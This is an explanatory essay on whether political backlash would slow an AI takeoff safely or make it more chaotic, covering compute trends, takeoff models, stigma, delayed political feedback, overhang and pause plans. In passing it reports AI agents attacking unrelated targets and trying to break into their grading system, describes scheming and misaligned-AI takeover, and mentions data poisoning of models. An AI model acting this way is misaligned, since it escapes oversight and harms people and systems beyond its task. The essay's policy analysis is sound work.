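# Whether political backlash would slow an AI takeoff safely or make it more chaotic

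## What a political brake on AI takeoff would have to do

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Public opposition to AI grew quickly in the United States during 2025 and 2026, and people who worry about takeoff disagree over whether it would help. Some hope it will slow AI development long enough for researchers to catch up on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Others expect political action to come late, target the wrong things and make a dangerous period more chaotic.

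### Takeoff and its inputs

Writers have meant very different things by a "fast" takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents two well-known definitions. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months to years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, which would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. For political purposes, it is enough to distinguish between a fast takeoff that takes months and a slow one that takes many years, long enough for several elections.

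Progress in AI depends on compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), algorithms, talent and money. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how fast most of these are improving or growing. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate may be higher.

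Talent is missing from that product, although it was people who found the better algorithms. It matters most for takeoff because AI systems can increasingly supply it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the resulting loop as an equation:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. K is the compute a developer owns, and x is the share of that compute used to make models more capable. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when models of capability F help with it, and Gan lets it rise tenfold over the takeoff. Gan sets the exponent ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Gan assumes a takeoff of 18 months, an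 estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of the progress then takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These values are all assumptions for a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months throughout. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems drive the takeoff by improving AI algorithms, with little need for new chips or buildings.

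Some people doubt that an AI takeoff would be fast. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues from simulations that great intelligence speeds up discovery only when there are many possible answers and the evidence is noisy. When the remaining tasks were easy, the speed-up shrank to 1.8 times. In the physical world, sorting through many noisy possibilities requires experiments, which take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, since even digital researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl on the companies' "hype train". If the doubters are right, ordinary politics has years to respond, and much of the worry about timing is unnecessary.

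### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI models now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. People still mostly chose the direction. Where a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time, but where the human had chosen well, models did better in only about 20 percent of cases. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Leading American developers voluntarily withhold their strongest frontier models (those at or near the highest existing capability) from the public for fear of misuse,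 as McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash*. A developer can still use such a model inside the company (internal deployment), so capability can climb steeply in the laboratory while daily life changes little. Some voluntary braking is already under way. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

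### Backlash and the routes it can take

Backlash means organized public opposition to AI: protests, votes, local bans, lawsuits, boycotts, or a stigma on working in the industry. Dislike alone is not enough. McGuire cites polling in which 26 percent of American voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative, but notes that AI was absent from Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. AI lacked salience, the weight an issue carries when people vote or act, which can differ a good deal from the opinions they give pollsters.

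Public anger can affect AI development most directly through permits, because data centers need land, water and electricity, and local officials can deny the permits for them. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, describes how local opposition blocked several large projects in Arizona, and how worries over power costs helped Democrats in Georgia win their first seats since 2007 on the commission that regulates utilities. Elections also change who writes the laws. Control of Congress is about to change hands, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are building. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed a national moratorium (a legal halt for a set time or until certain conditions are met) on data-center construction. Legislators, unlike zoning boards, could also impose a moratorium on large training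 runs or require tests before a company uses a new model internally.

Political backlash can affect AI companies' access to money through investors and their access to talent through stigma. Investors who expect blocked sites and hostile laws may lend less or demand higher returns. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. Stigma could presumably have the opposite effect on recruiting, with engineers avoiding an employer their friends despise.

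These routes do not reach every input equally. Permits and investors affect compute and money, but developers can improve algorithms without a building permit. Even if backlash stopped all growth in spending on AI hardware, the compute needed to run a given AI workload would still fall by a factor of at least four each year, according to estimates by Genewein and colleagues.

### Two camps and a middle view

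The hopeful camp starts from an argument in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: making AI safe takes time, and with too little of it before each new stage of development, humanity could permanently lose control. On that view, almost anything that slows the race is worth considering. The worried camp looks at the policies that angry politics tends to produce. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives broad bans on new data centers as its example of a poorly reasoned response. A middle view distinguishes a negotiated slowdown from an uncontrolled one. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to go slower. This is usually called pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives in a given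 jurisdiction. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is closer to this group than to the hopeful camp, because he wants society to build the brakes but also lists ways that using them could do harm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses a problem with the middle view, which is that its best-known advocate runs the company that is winning the race, and it is far from obvious that the industry should set its own speed.

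### Five tests of a brake

Whether a brake is the negotiated or the uncontrolled kind depends on what it does. It makes takeoff safer if it takes effect in time, applies to the dangerous activity, is orderly and adjustable, survives pressure from rivals, and gains time that people then use for alignment and oversight. A brake may meet only some of these conditions.

A political brake would be hard to time because most of the risk may fall in a short period. Gan's scenario puts three quarters of the total risk in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed takeoff crosses in its last three months. A law that took effect in month 16 would come after more than a year of comparative calm and still miss part of the most dangerous period. People also tend to act after something has visibly gone wrong, and internal deployment hides a good deal from them. That explains the interest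 in warning shots, alarming incidents short of catastrophe that could change what the public or governments do. Amodei describes a possible warning shot from 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including an attempt to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt. A brake that comes too late is the greatest worry, but one can also come too early. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

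A political brake would also have to act on the activity that is dangerous for anyone worried about takeoff, which is training stronger frontier models and using them internally to build the next ones. Public anger is often about other things. The Americans whom Lissner brought together in late 2025 talked about electricity bills, jobs, schools, misinformation and the hum of data centers. Opposition on those grounds can still slow research, since research needs chips, but the effect may be weak. In Gan's baseline, a developer gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A company that loses a planned data center can take the shortfall out of the customers' share, so that the public bears the slowdown while research continues much as before. Even if the whole loss fell on research, halving the research compute would slow progress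 by only about 29 percent, if progress scales with the square root of research compute.

An orderly brake has rules that companies and governments know in advance, and somebody can tighten or loosen it as evidence comes in. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which is a usable minimum. The opposite is what McGuire calls "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis", which might protect nobody and damage the industry as well. A badly planned ending can also do harm because of overhang, the stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose all capability research stops for the first 12 months of the takeoff while compute keeps doubling every six. The developer then has four times as much compute and, by Gan's equation, does research twice as fast at any given level of capability.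 Once the halt ends, the takeoff takes about 11 months instead of 18, so a year's halt delays its end by only about five months and makes the climb steeper. A rule that released the new compute gradually would avoid much of this.

Many people who would like a slowdown do not expect one because of competition from rivals. Anthropic argues that if a single company stops, the main result is that another takes the lead. A single country has somewhat more room to stop. In Gan's calibration, a rival six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. It takes longer than six months because the rival has relied partly on the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to borrow as the gap closes. Well before that year is up, political leaders may turn to override, in which a higher authority sets aside public or local resistance, usually on grounds of national competition. President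 Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened to deny federal funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, was a move of this sort. Genewein and colleagues think military and economic competition could defeat a deliberate slowdown even where the public wants one. Lissner doubts that voters who have lost their jobs will care about outrunning China, and this disagreement is one of the main cruxes of the subject. A brake that fails under this pressure is either overridden or holds at home while a less careful rival takes the lead.

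Lastly, somebody has to use the time that a brake provides. Extra months help only if safety research turns them into protection, and Gan observes that nobody has measured how productive such research is. Gan's model of two racing countries relies on assumed numbers, but it illustrates how much could depend on that research. In the model, full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 29 percent if the leader moves its research compute into safety, but only to 71 percent if it gives all its compute to customers. These results assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the two pauses leave the risk at 94 and 96 percent, hardly better than the 99 percent of an open race. Oversight also needs the extra months, for instance to place outside evaluators inside the companies,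 which Anthropic has begun to do. A very broad pause could also waste the time. Carlsmith points out that the most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development, have trouble making room for the alignment research that the pause was supposed to allow.

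## The theory that backlash slows AI and buys useful time

The hope that backlash will help depends on an angry public being able to slow AI down and on alignment researchers benefiting from the extra time.

### Stigma and four chokepoints

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in May 2023 that a public that learned to hate AI could cut off the people, money and equipment needed to develop it. He was writing for an essay contest on the chances of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) by 2043. He thought forecasters paid too much attention to technical difficulty and took it for granted that these resources would keep coming.

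The argument starts with events that make people angry. Miller expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. The first to lose their jobs might be lawyers, accountants and programmers, who know how to organize and would have time to do it. Sexual uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography and chatbots that imitate someone's neighbor or former lover, would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists, stalkers and hostile states would use drones and hacked cars as weapons. Each of these would stir up fears that novels and films have encouraged since *Frankenstein*.

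For backlash to slow AI much, public anger has to become moral stigma. People who merely disapprove of a job will still have dinner with someone who does it, but stigma makes the public see the job as evil and taints anyone who deals with it. It can therefore affect everyone an AI company depends on. Researchers may leave, because they are used to admiration and can earn good money in cybersecurity or games. Investors may put AI on the same list as tobacco and weapons, and large companies may sell their AI laboratories to rescue their share prices. Suppliers, from cloud providers and banks to caterers, may drop AI customers to protect their own reputations. Stigma can also lead to legal restrictions, since in Miller's view legislators mostly codify a stigma that already exists, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and with human cloning in the 1990s.

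Miller thought that regulation alone would slow AI only weakly, because determined people evade it. Stigma needs fewer inspectors, since friends and neighbors do the watching. It might even make global rules possible. If people in both America and China came to see AGI research as evil, their governments could agree to restrain it, and otherwise they probably could not. Miller took no position in the essay on whether any of this would be good. In a reply to a reader, however, Miller described the right amount of stigma as enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone gets hurt. The reader doubted that anyone could calibrate it.

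In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that broad condemnation of AI would influence job choices, laboratory policies and national laws, and listed valuable technologies that societies have already held back out of caution. The American drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone in any country edits the genes of human babies, and this restraint did not require a treaty. Grace also explains that a norm can spread beyond the people who believe in it, because once people risk shame for failing to condemn something, they condemn it whether or not they agree.

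But nobody had built a large business on gene-edited babies before the stigma set in, whereas AI already has employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on its growth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects these people to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with the money and political power to fight back.

Parts of Miller's sequence have happened. Hollywood writers seeking protection against AI were already on strike when he wrote. Jedlička lists that strike among the first acts of resistance, along with later hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage frontier models by poisoning their training data. Companion chatbots have spread, and there are documented cases of delusion and suicidality among heavy chatbot users. Miller expected malicious people to be behind the violence, but the cyberattacks Amodei describes came from AI agents acting on their own. Politics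 has changed too, though in a way Miller did not discuss, with local officials refusing permits for data centers.

There is less evidence of the stigma itself. The recruits in Amodei's account were choosing between AI companies, not leaving the field. An investor who worries about blocked sites is worried about returns, which is different from the revulsion Miller had in mind. Jedlička judges that the protests so far have been too small to halt the spread of AI. Miller also allowed 20 years for the backlash to take effect, but one of his readers feared that the public would have only a short time between realizing that AI threatened everyone's job and losing the power to do anything about it.

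### Leicht's self-slowing loop

A backlash that grows as AI progress speeds up would partly answer that fear. Anton Leicht's April 2025 essay *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues for such a link. A homeostatic system corrects its own departures from normal, as the body does with its temperature. Leicht thinks AI progress may work this way because three kinds of friction increase as it speeds up.

The first effect is strain inside the companies. A developer with a sudden rush of customers has to hire lawyers, marketers, support staff and managers, and large product companies are often poor at invention. Smaller rivals cannot easily take over the research, because the incumbents hold contracts for the best chips, which are scarce. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three.

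Compute is a harder limit because the chips available in 2027 depend mostly on decisions people made by 2025. If AI becomes much more useful in the meantime, customers will want more of those chips, leaving fewer for researchers. Efficiency gains help, but an AI agent that works for twice as long and gets twice as much use needs four times the compute, and Leicht expects demand to grow faster than efficiency. A developer could reserve compute for research by giving customers less, but Leicht expects customers to get priority. The developer's choice depends largely on how badly it needs the revenue.

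The third friction is backlash, which Leicht argues depends on how quickly the technology arrives. Mechanized weaving arrived suddenly and set off violent uprisings, while mechanized farming arrived gradually enough for displaced workers to find other jobs in the cities, and the reaction was milder. A rapid AI takeoff would be more like weaving. Contrary to what the scenario *AI 2027* assumes, Leicht expected the Trump administration to crack down once AI hit workers hard, and its opponents to gain votes if it did not. So far the administration has instead issued an order against state AI laws, and the calls for restrictions in the incoming Congress better fit the prediction about its opponents.

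Leicht considers several ways AI could escape the loop, and events since April 2025 have made some of them look more likely. The most serious is AI-driven research. Leicht replied that a shortage of engineers was not what held AI back, because many second-tier developers employed good ones and had made no major progress. That reply is less convincing now that AI models do a growing share of the research. Genewein and colleagues explain why the number of researchers could matter. Research tends to get harder as a field matures, and keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking compute from other work.

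Leicht's other reply is stronger. New methods still need compute, so even a large number of AI researchers would face the same chip shortage. The central dispute about a software intelligence explosion is how much that shortage would slow them, and Leicht concedes that anyone convinced by the case for such an explosion may not be persuaded by the loop.

AI could also ease the bottlenecks, either by improving chip manufacturing or by helping governments guide people through the disruption. Leicht calls this possible but slow, and says that if the theory is wrong, this is a likely reason. Better government would calm the public by removing its grievances. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario about how the world might slow AI down, includes an extreme example. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes its "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person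 per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Payments of that size might end the anger over lost jobs, and with it the public pressure to slow AI, even if alignment remained unsolved and AI was still dangerous.

Finally, developers might keep improving AI without releasing much of it. Leicht doubts that they could, because they will soon need investment equal to a sizable part of a country's GDP, and investors will want to see results in the real economy. Since Leicht wrote, the leading American developers have begun withholding their strongest models. Leicht's argument is a good one against a decade of secrecy, but it is weaker against an 18-month takeoff, since products already on sale might well keep investors satisfied for that long.

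### A loop with a delay

Genewein and colleagues also list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, and describe accidents, backlash and regulation as affecting one another. A large accident, or a credible near miss, could change public preferences, legal liability and the thresholds in existing rules enough to make the next big step in AI politically impossible, even if it were technically feasible. They leave open how strong this effect would be. They also report the opposing argument that capping progress could itself destabilize societies by delaying advances in medicine and the economy.

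Jedlička starts from scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of the economy, culture and politics. These scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss of control and almost none that counteracts it, which Jedlička finds implausible given how often people have organized against disruptive technology. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that superintelligence is approaching. This change could come before superintelligence and redirect or even prevent it.

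Feedback can steady a system or make it lurch, depending on how late it comes. A simple equation illustrates the difference:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the gap between the pace of AI and the pace the public tolerates, t is time in years, τ is the delay before politics responds to the gap, and the constant k is the strength of the response. With k = 1 per year, a gap of 1 triggers a response that would close the gap if sustained for a year. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

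How the gap behaves depends on the product kτ. Substituting e^(λt) into the equation gives λ = −k·e^(−λτ). The gap can shrink without overshooting only if λ has a real value, which requires kτ to be at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the gap overshoots zero and oscillates. The oscillations die away if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57, and grow if it is above. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives these thresholds, and *An Introduction to Delay Differential Equations with Applications to the Life Sciences* (Smith, 2011) has a chapter on delayed negative feedback. At exactly π/2, the oscillations stay the same size and each full cycle lasts four delays, a result that also appears in *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026).

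Suppose that k = 1 per year, and that the gap has stood at 1 for at least the length of the delay when the public begins to push back. Solving the equation for three delays gives the following:

| Delay | kτ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.33 | Falls to 0.22 after one year and 0.03 after two, with no overshoot |
| 1 year | 1 | Reaches zero after one year, overshoots to −0.5 after two, rebounds to 0.24 in the fifth year, then settles |
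| 2 years | 2 | Overshoots to −1.5 after three years and rebounds to 2.1 in the seventh; each swing is about 40 percent larger than the last |

A negative gap means AI is moving more slowly than the public would accept. With a one-year delay, the gap has closed by the end of the first year, but politicians are still reacting to last year's anger and keep tightening the rules. Later, they are also too slow to loosen them. Grace's strep A vaccine example may be a real overshoot, and it lasted decades.

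A stronger backlash can therefore make the pace of AI less steady. With a one-year delay, any k above 0.37 causes an overshoot, and any k above 1.57 makes the swings grow. But a weak response leaves a larger gap if AI keeps accelerating. If the acceleration adds a constant amount, a, to the gap every year, the gap settles at a/k instead of zero, if it settles at all, so halving the strength of the response doubles the remaining gap. Getting both a small gap and a steady pace requires a shorter delay. Even a four-month delay is long for a fast takeoff, though, because the gap still takes a year to shrink by about four-fifths, while the second half of Gan's takeoff takes three months.

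Real politics would differ from the equation in several ways. People who respond to forecasts can act before the gap opens, as in Jedlička's social singularity, which would shorten or even remove the delay. Internal deployment lengthens the delay because people can't protest against models they don't know about. The response also may not be smooth or proportional to the gap. Jedlička points out that unrest can erupt suddenly after years of quiet, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power for decades.

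### What the extra time is worth

Even a successful slowdown has to be well timed. Some of the work it allows mainly needs calendar time, while other work goes much better with help from advanced AI models.

Institutional work is mostly of the first kind. Governments have to negotiate agreements, pass laws and train inspectors, and citizens need time to argue about what values powerful AI should have. Alexander says the equipment for America and China to monitor each other's data centers would take one or two years to get ready. Technical research can run into human limits too. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a plan by Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, who both co-wrote *AI 2040*. Greenblatt is also chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The two expect that once AI systems do most of the safety research, the limit will be how fast people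 can understand and check it, so smarter systems would not help much.

Other safety work needs more capable models. Scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals, becomes a serious concern only once models are capable enough to do real damage this way. In the roadmap, this begins roughly when AI triples the effective labor going into AI research. Models at that level can also do a great deal of safety work themselves. Larsen and Greenblatt therefore recommend that a company with a short lead keep advancing its AI for a while and, by default, pause when the AI is just capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research. Each month of a later pause produces more safety work, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they are worried about.

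This advice depends on keeping control of the models until then, and the authors accept some risk of losing it. They would pause earlier if control were failing or if the company had a long lead. An early slowdown could also give China very little advantage if security were so poor that China was advancing mainly by using stolen American models, because its progress would slow too. In 2022, Grace had already heard a version of the argument for late pauses used as a reason not to slow AI at all. The argument was that early delay gains little if safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives.

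A backlash is unlikely to arrive just when a company reaches an internal capability threshold. If blocked data centers slow AI several years earlier, they mostly add calendar time. That time could be valuable for laws and verification if somebody is working on them, and if methods that accumulate unused during the delay don't later speed AI up enough to cancel the gain. The best months for technical safety research would come later, and only if some restraint were still in force.

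Alexander thinks an agreement to slow AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because agreements break down. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Even with strict inspections, each side might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to turn those into a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a small laboratory could train a dangerous AI. A longer delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to other disasters that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

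### Political will and lead time

Greenblatt's 2025 post "Plans A, B, C, and D" connects the time available for safety to political will. *AI 2040* uses the same scheme and adds a Plan S. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the scheme in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan D is a race to superintelligence in which the safety staff may be unable to stop their own company. Under Plan C, a responsible company in front spends its lead, assumed to be 1 to 12 months, on safety. Plan C also covers a government willing to regulate as far as it can without losing to China. Under Plan B, the United States goes further and sabotages rival projects to gain a buffer. Plan A is a coordinated slowdown with China, which in *AI 2040* moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A would replace a breakneck race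 with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Plan S shuts everything down. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for it but considers it unstable and hard to win support for.

Larsen and Greenblatt acknowledge that a few months might achieve little. In *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. If that is right, extending the delay from months to a decade matters more than anything a single company does with its lead, and only governments can extend it that far. Backlash could help most here. The roadmap already recommends demonstrating AI's risks to make governments more willing to make sacrifices for more time, and angry voters could have the same effect. Greenblatt does not think Plan A is likely, but in a comment that Zvi quotes he calls it worth pushing for, because verification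 and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit even if the rest went badly.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that the extra decade would solve alignment. He expects people who work on it with AI's help to converge on wrong answers. He values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S and stop.

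Voters who want action on AI may want something different from Plan A. Plan A describes a 2028 presidential race in which the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the simplest idea would win such a race, and that it would be a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover is much easier to explain at a rally than a technical treaty with China.

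## The theory that a badly aimed slowdown adds to the danger

The ideas that win elections may produce policies that make an AI takeoff more dangerous than no slowdown would. People who already feared AI debated this in 2023, after an open letter with thousands of signatories asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organized the debate, and Scott Alexander summarized it in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nobody could be found to defend a plain six-month pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, by the critic Nora Belrose, went further and distinguished the ideal pause from the one that real governments would impose if campaigners got their way. This distinction matters even more for backlash, since angry voters are unlikely to get the policy an alignment researcher would draft.

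### Overhang

Belrose thinks almost all the danger of misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, each model is only a little stronger than the last, so researchers can use the previous, well-tested model to help find and fix its faults. A jump leaves them without that help. An overhang of chips or methods built up during a halt could cause such a jump when the halt ends.

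The size of the jump depends on what the halt stops. Suppose that more and better chips triple effective compute each year and better algorithms triple it again, which is close to the estimates by Genewein and colleagues. Effective compute then normally grows ninefold a year, or threefold every six months. If a government freezes the stock of chips for a year, better algorithms still triple effective compute, so developers end the year only six months behind. If chipmakers keep producing during the freeze and developers switch on the stockpiled chips afterwards, effective compute triples at once and the delay disappears.

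Under a halt on training frontier models, by contrast, companies keep installing chips and improving algorithms on smaller models, while the strongest model stays the same. When the halt ends, they can train a model with nine times the effective compute of the last one, and nobody will have studied any model in between. In the table, effective compute at the start is set to 1.

| What stops for a year | Frontier training at the end of the year | As soon as the halt ends | Lasting delay |
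|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 | None |
| Growth in chips, with no stockpile | 3 | 3 | 6 months |
| Growth in chips, with a stockpile | 3 | 9 | None |
| Frontier training only | 1 | 9 | None, apart from the time a new training run takes |
| Frontier training and all algorithm research | 1 | 3 | 6 months |

This complicates the case for a well-aimed slowdown, because a halt on frontier training stops the dangerous activity but can produce the largest jump. A ban on new data centers, such as the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, is much less precise but causes no jump as long as nobody stockpiles chips. Companies would probably send expensive chips abroad rather than leave them in a warehouse, which would shorten the delay. In an August 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, Leicht said that Australia could add a few gigawatts of data centers fairly quickly.

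*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the related point that holding back money, chips or algorithms leaves more of the other two unused. If automated AI research is close, a pause in algorithm research could greatly raise the takeoff's top speed, because developers would have enough hardware to run many more automated researchers when the takeoff began.

One reply is that a halt on frontier training would also slow algorithm research, which needs compute because the benefits of some methods only show up in large models. If algorithms improved 1.7-fold during a one-year halt instead of threefold, effective compute would jump 5.2-fold when it ended, and developers would stay about three months behind their old schedule. The length of the halt matters too. Belrose expects the computing power a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, which would make AI systems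 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. At that rate, a six-month pause would make them only about 15 percent faster, although growth in the number of chips would add more.

Another reply is that governments can lift a halt gradually. Belrose objects that this only partly helps, because the hardware available to developers would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. That is true if the aim is to return to the old schedule, but a regulator could let developers remain behind it. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year, and a developer that waits a year can follow the path it would have taken anyway, at the same pace, using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest can go to safety research or serving customers.

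Such a restart requires capping research after the halt ends, and Belrose doubts that politicians would manage anything so careful. As countries outside the pause caught up, voters and companies would press for a quick end. Even a pause that both sides keep becomes more fragile with time. In Gan's model of two racing countries, the one behind needs 12 months to catch up before a mutual pause but only 5.7 months after two years of one, because compute has kept growing.

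However, a steeper climb is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan splits the risk into a part that builds up every month a dangerous model is in use and a part that comes with each step to a stronger model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month halt at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, because the model in use during the halt is fairly weak and the developer then passes more quickly through the levels where models are most dangerous. A halt that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because a much more dangerous model is in use during the halt. A steady slowdown can also raise the risk. If a rule held capability research to 7.7 percent of compute from the start, the takeoff would last 30 months instead of 18, and the extra exposure would add 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

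The benefit of the early halt depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. Belrose's argument contradicts this, and Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if the assumption is wrong. Overhang is fairly simple to calculate, but nobody has measured how much danger the extra speed adds.

### Rules that miss the laboratory

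A backlash may never halt AI training. Leicht told ChinaTalk that 10 percent unemployment would lead to a pause on deploying AI, but not necessarily on developing it. Voters would be upset that AI systems were suddenly everywhere, and the obvious response would be to stop companies from using them. Professions would also lobby for laws that require a human accountant or lawyer. A company could obey all these rules and keep training stronger models.

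This is why Leicht doubts that everyone who dislikes AI could unite behind a pause. If developers keep their best models to themselves, that may not bother people who fear for their jobs, but it should greatly worry people who fear a loss of control. Leicht worries most about disasters in which someone steals the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that make up a trained system) or a company loses control of a model that only its staff use, and filters on the public version prevent neither.

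A ban on commercial use could speed up research for a while. If the ban took effect at the start of Gan's baseline takeoff and the company moved the customers' share of its compute into capability research, that research would have 1.9 times as much compute. By Gan's equation, it would go about 38 percent faster at any given level of capability. If investors kept paying for new chips at the usual rate, the takeoff would last less than 15 months instead of 18.

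Investors might not keep funding a company with no customers. At the opposite extreme, its compute stops growing on the day of the ban. Even then, the company stays ahead of its old schedule for more than ten months before it falls behind, and its takeoff lasts about 23 months. Leicht thinks a crash in investment would be the most likely result of a pause meant to protect jobs. A ban on deployment might therefore slow AI eventually, but its first effect could be faster progress inside AI companies.

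Moving AI inside companies also hides it from customers, journalists and outside researchers, who can report problems with a public product. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often give their staff versions of a model that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs.

The laws in force or under discussion in January 2026 only partly made up for outsiders' inability to check the AI systems that companies use internally. According to Kwon and Casper, a bill in the US Congress would direct officials to evaluate AI for scheming and loss of control, but they could enforce its rules only when a company released a system externally. California and New York required developers to summarize the risks of internal use, but left terms such as "extensively" undefined and provided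 no independent way to check the summaries. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Internal systems also change continuously, and under the EU rules the developer largely decides when a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

Lawmakers could close many of these gaps without starting over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" can usually mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Other proposals focus on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep the AI they already have, roughly the reverse of a deployment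 ban. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

### Demands that go out of date

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that even a movement that started with the right demand would probably end up with the wrong one. AI safety policy has to change often because the technology does. But people who join a mass movement commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and they judge its success by whether it wins the demands. Leaders who change the demands look like traitors, and the movement splits.

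Leicht's example is a limit on training runs of about 10^25 operations, the individual calculations used to make a model. The number of calculations is only loosely related to the model's ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can match the result of a 10^25-operation run two years later with about a ninth of the calculations, and the rule no longer covers it. Bigger budgets also push many fairly ordinary models over the limit. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it work longer on each question. A movement that had campaigned for the 10^25 limit for years would find all this hard to explain.

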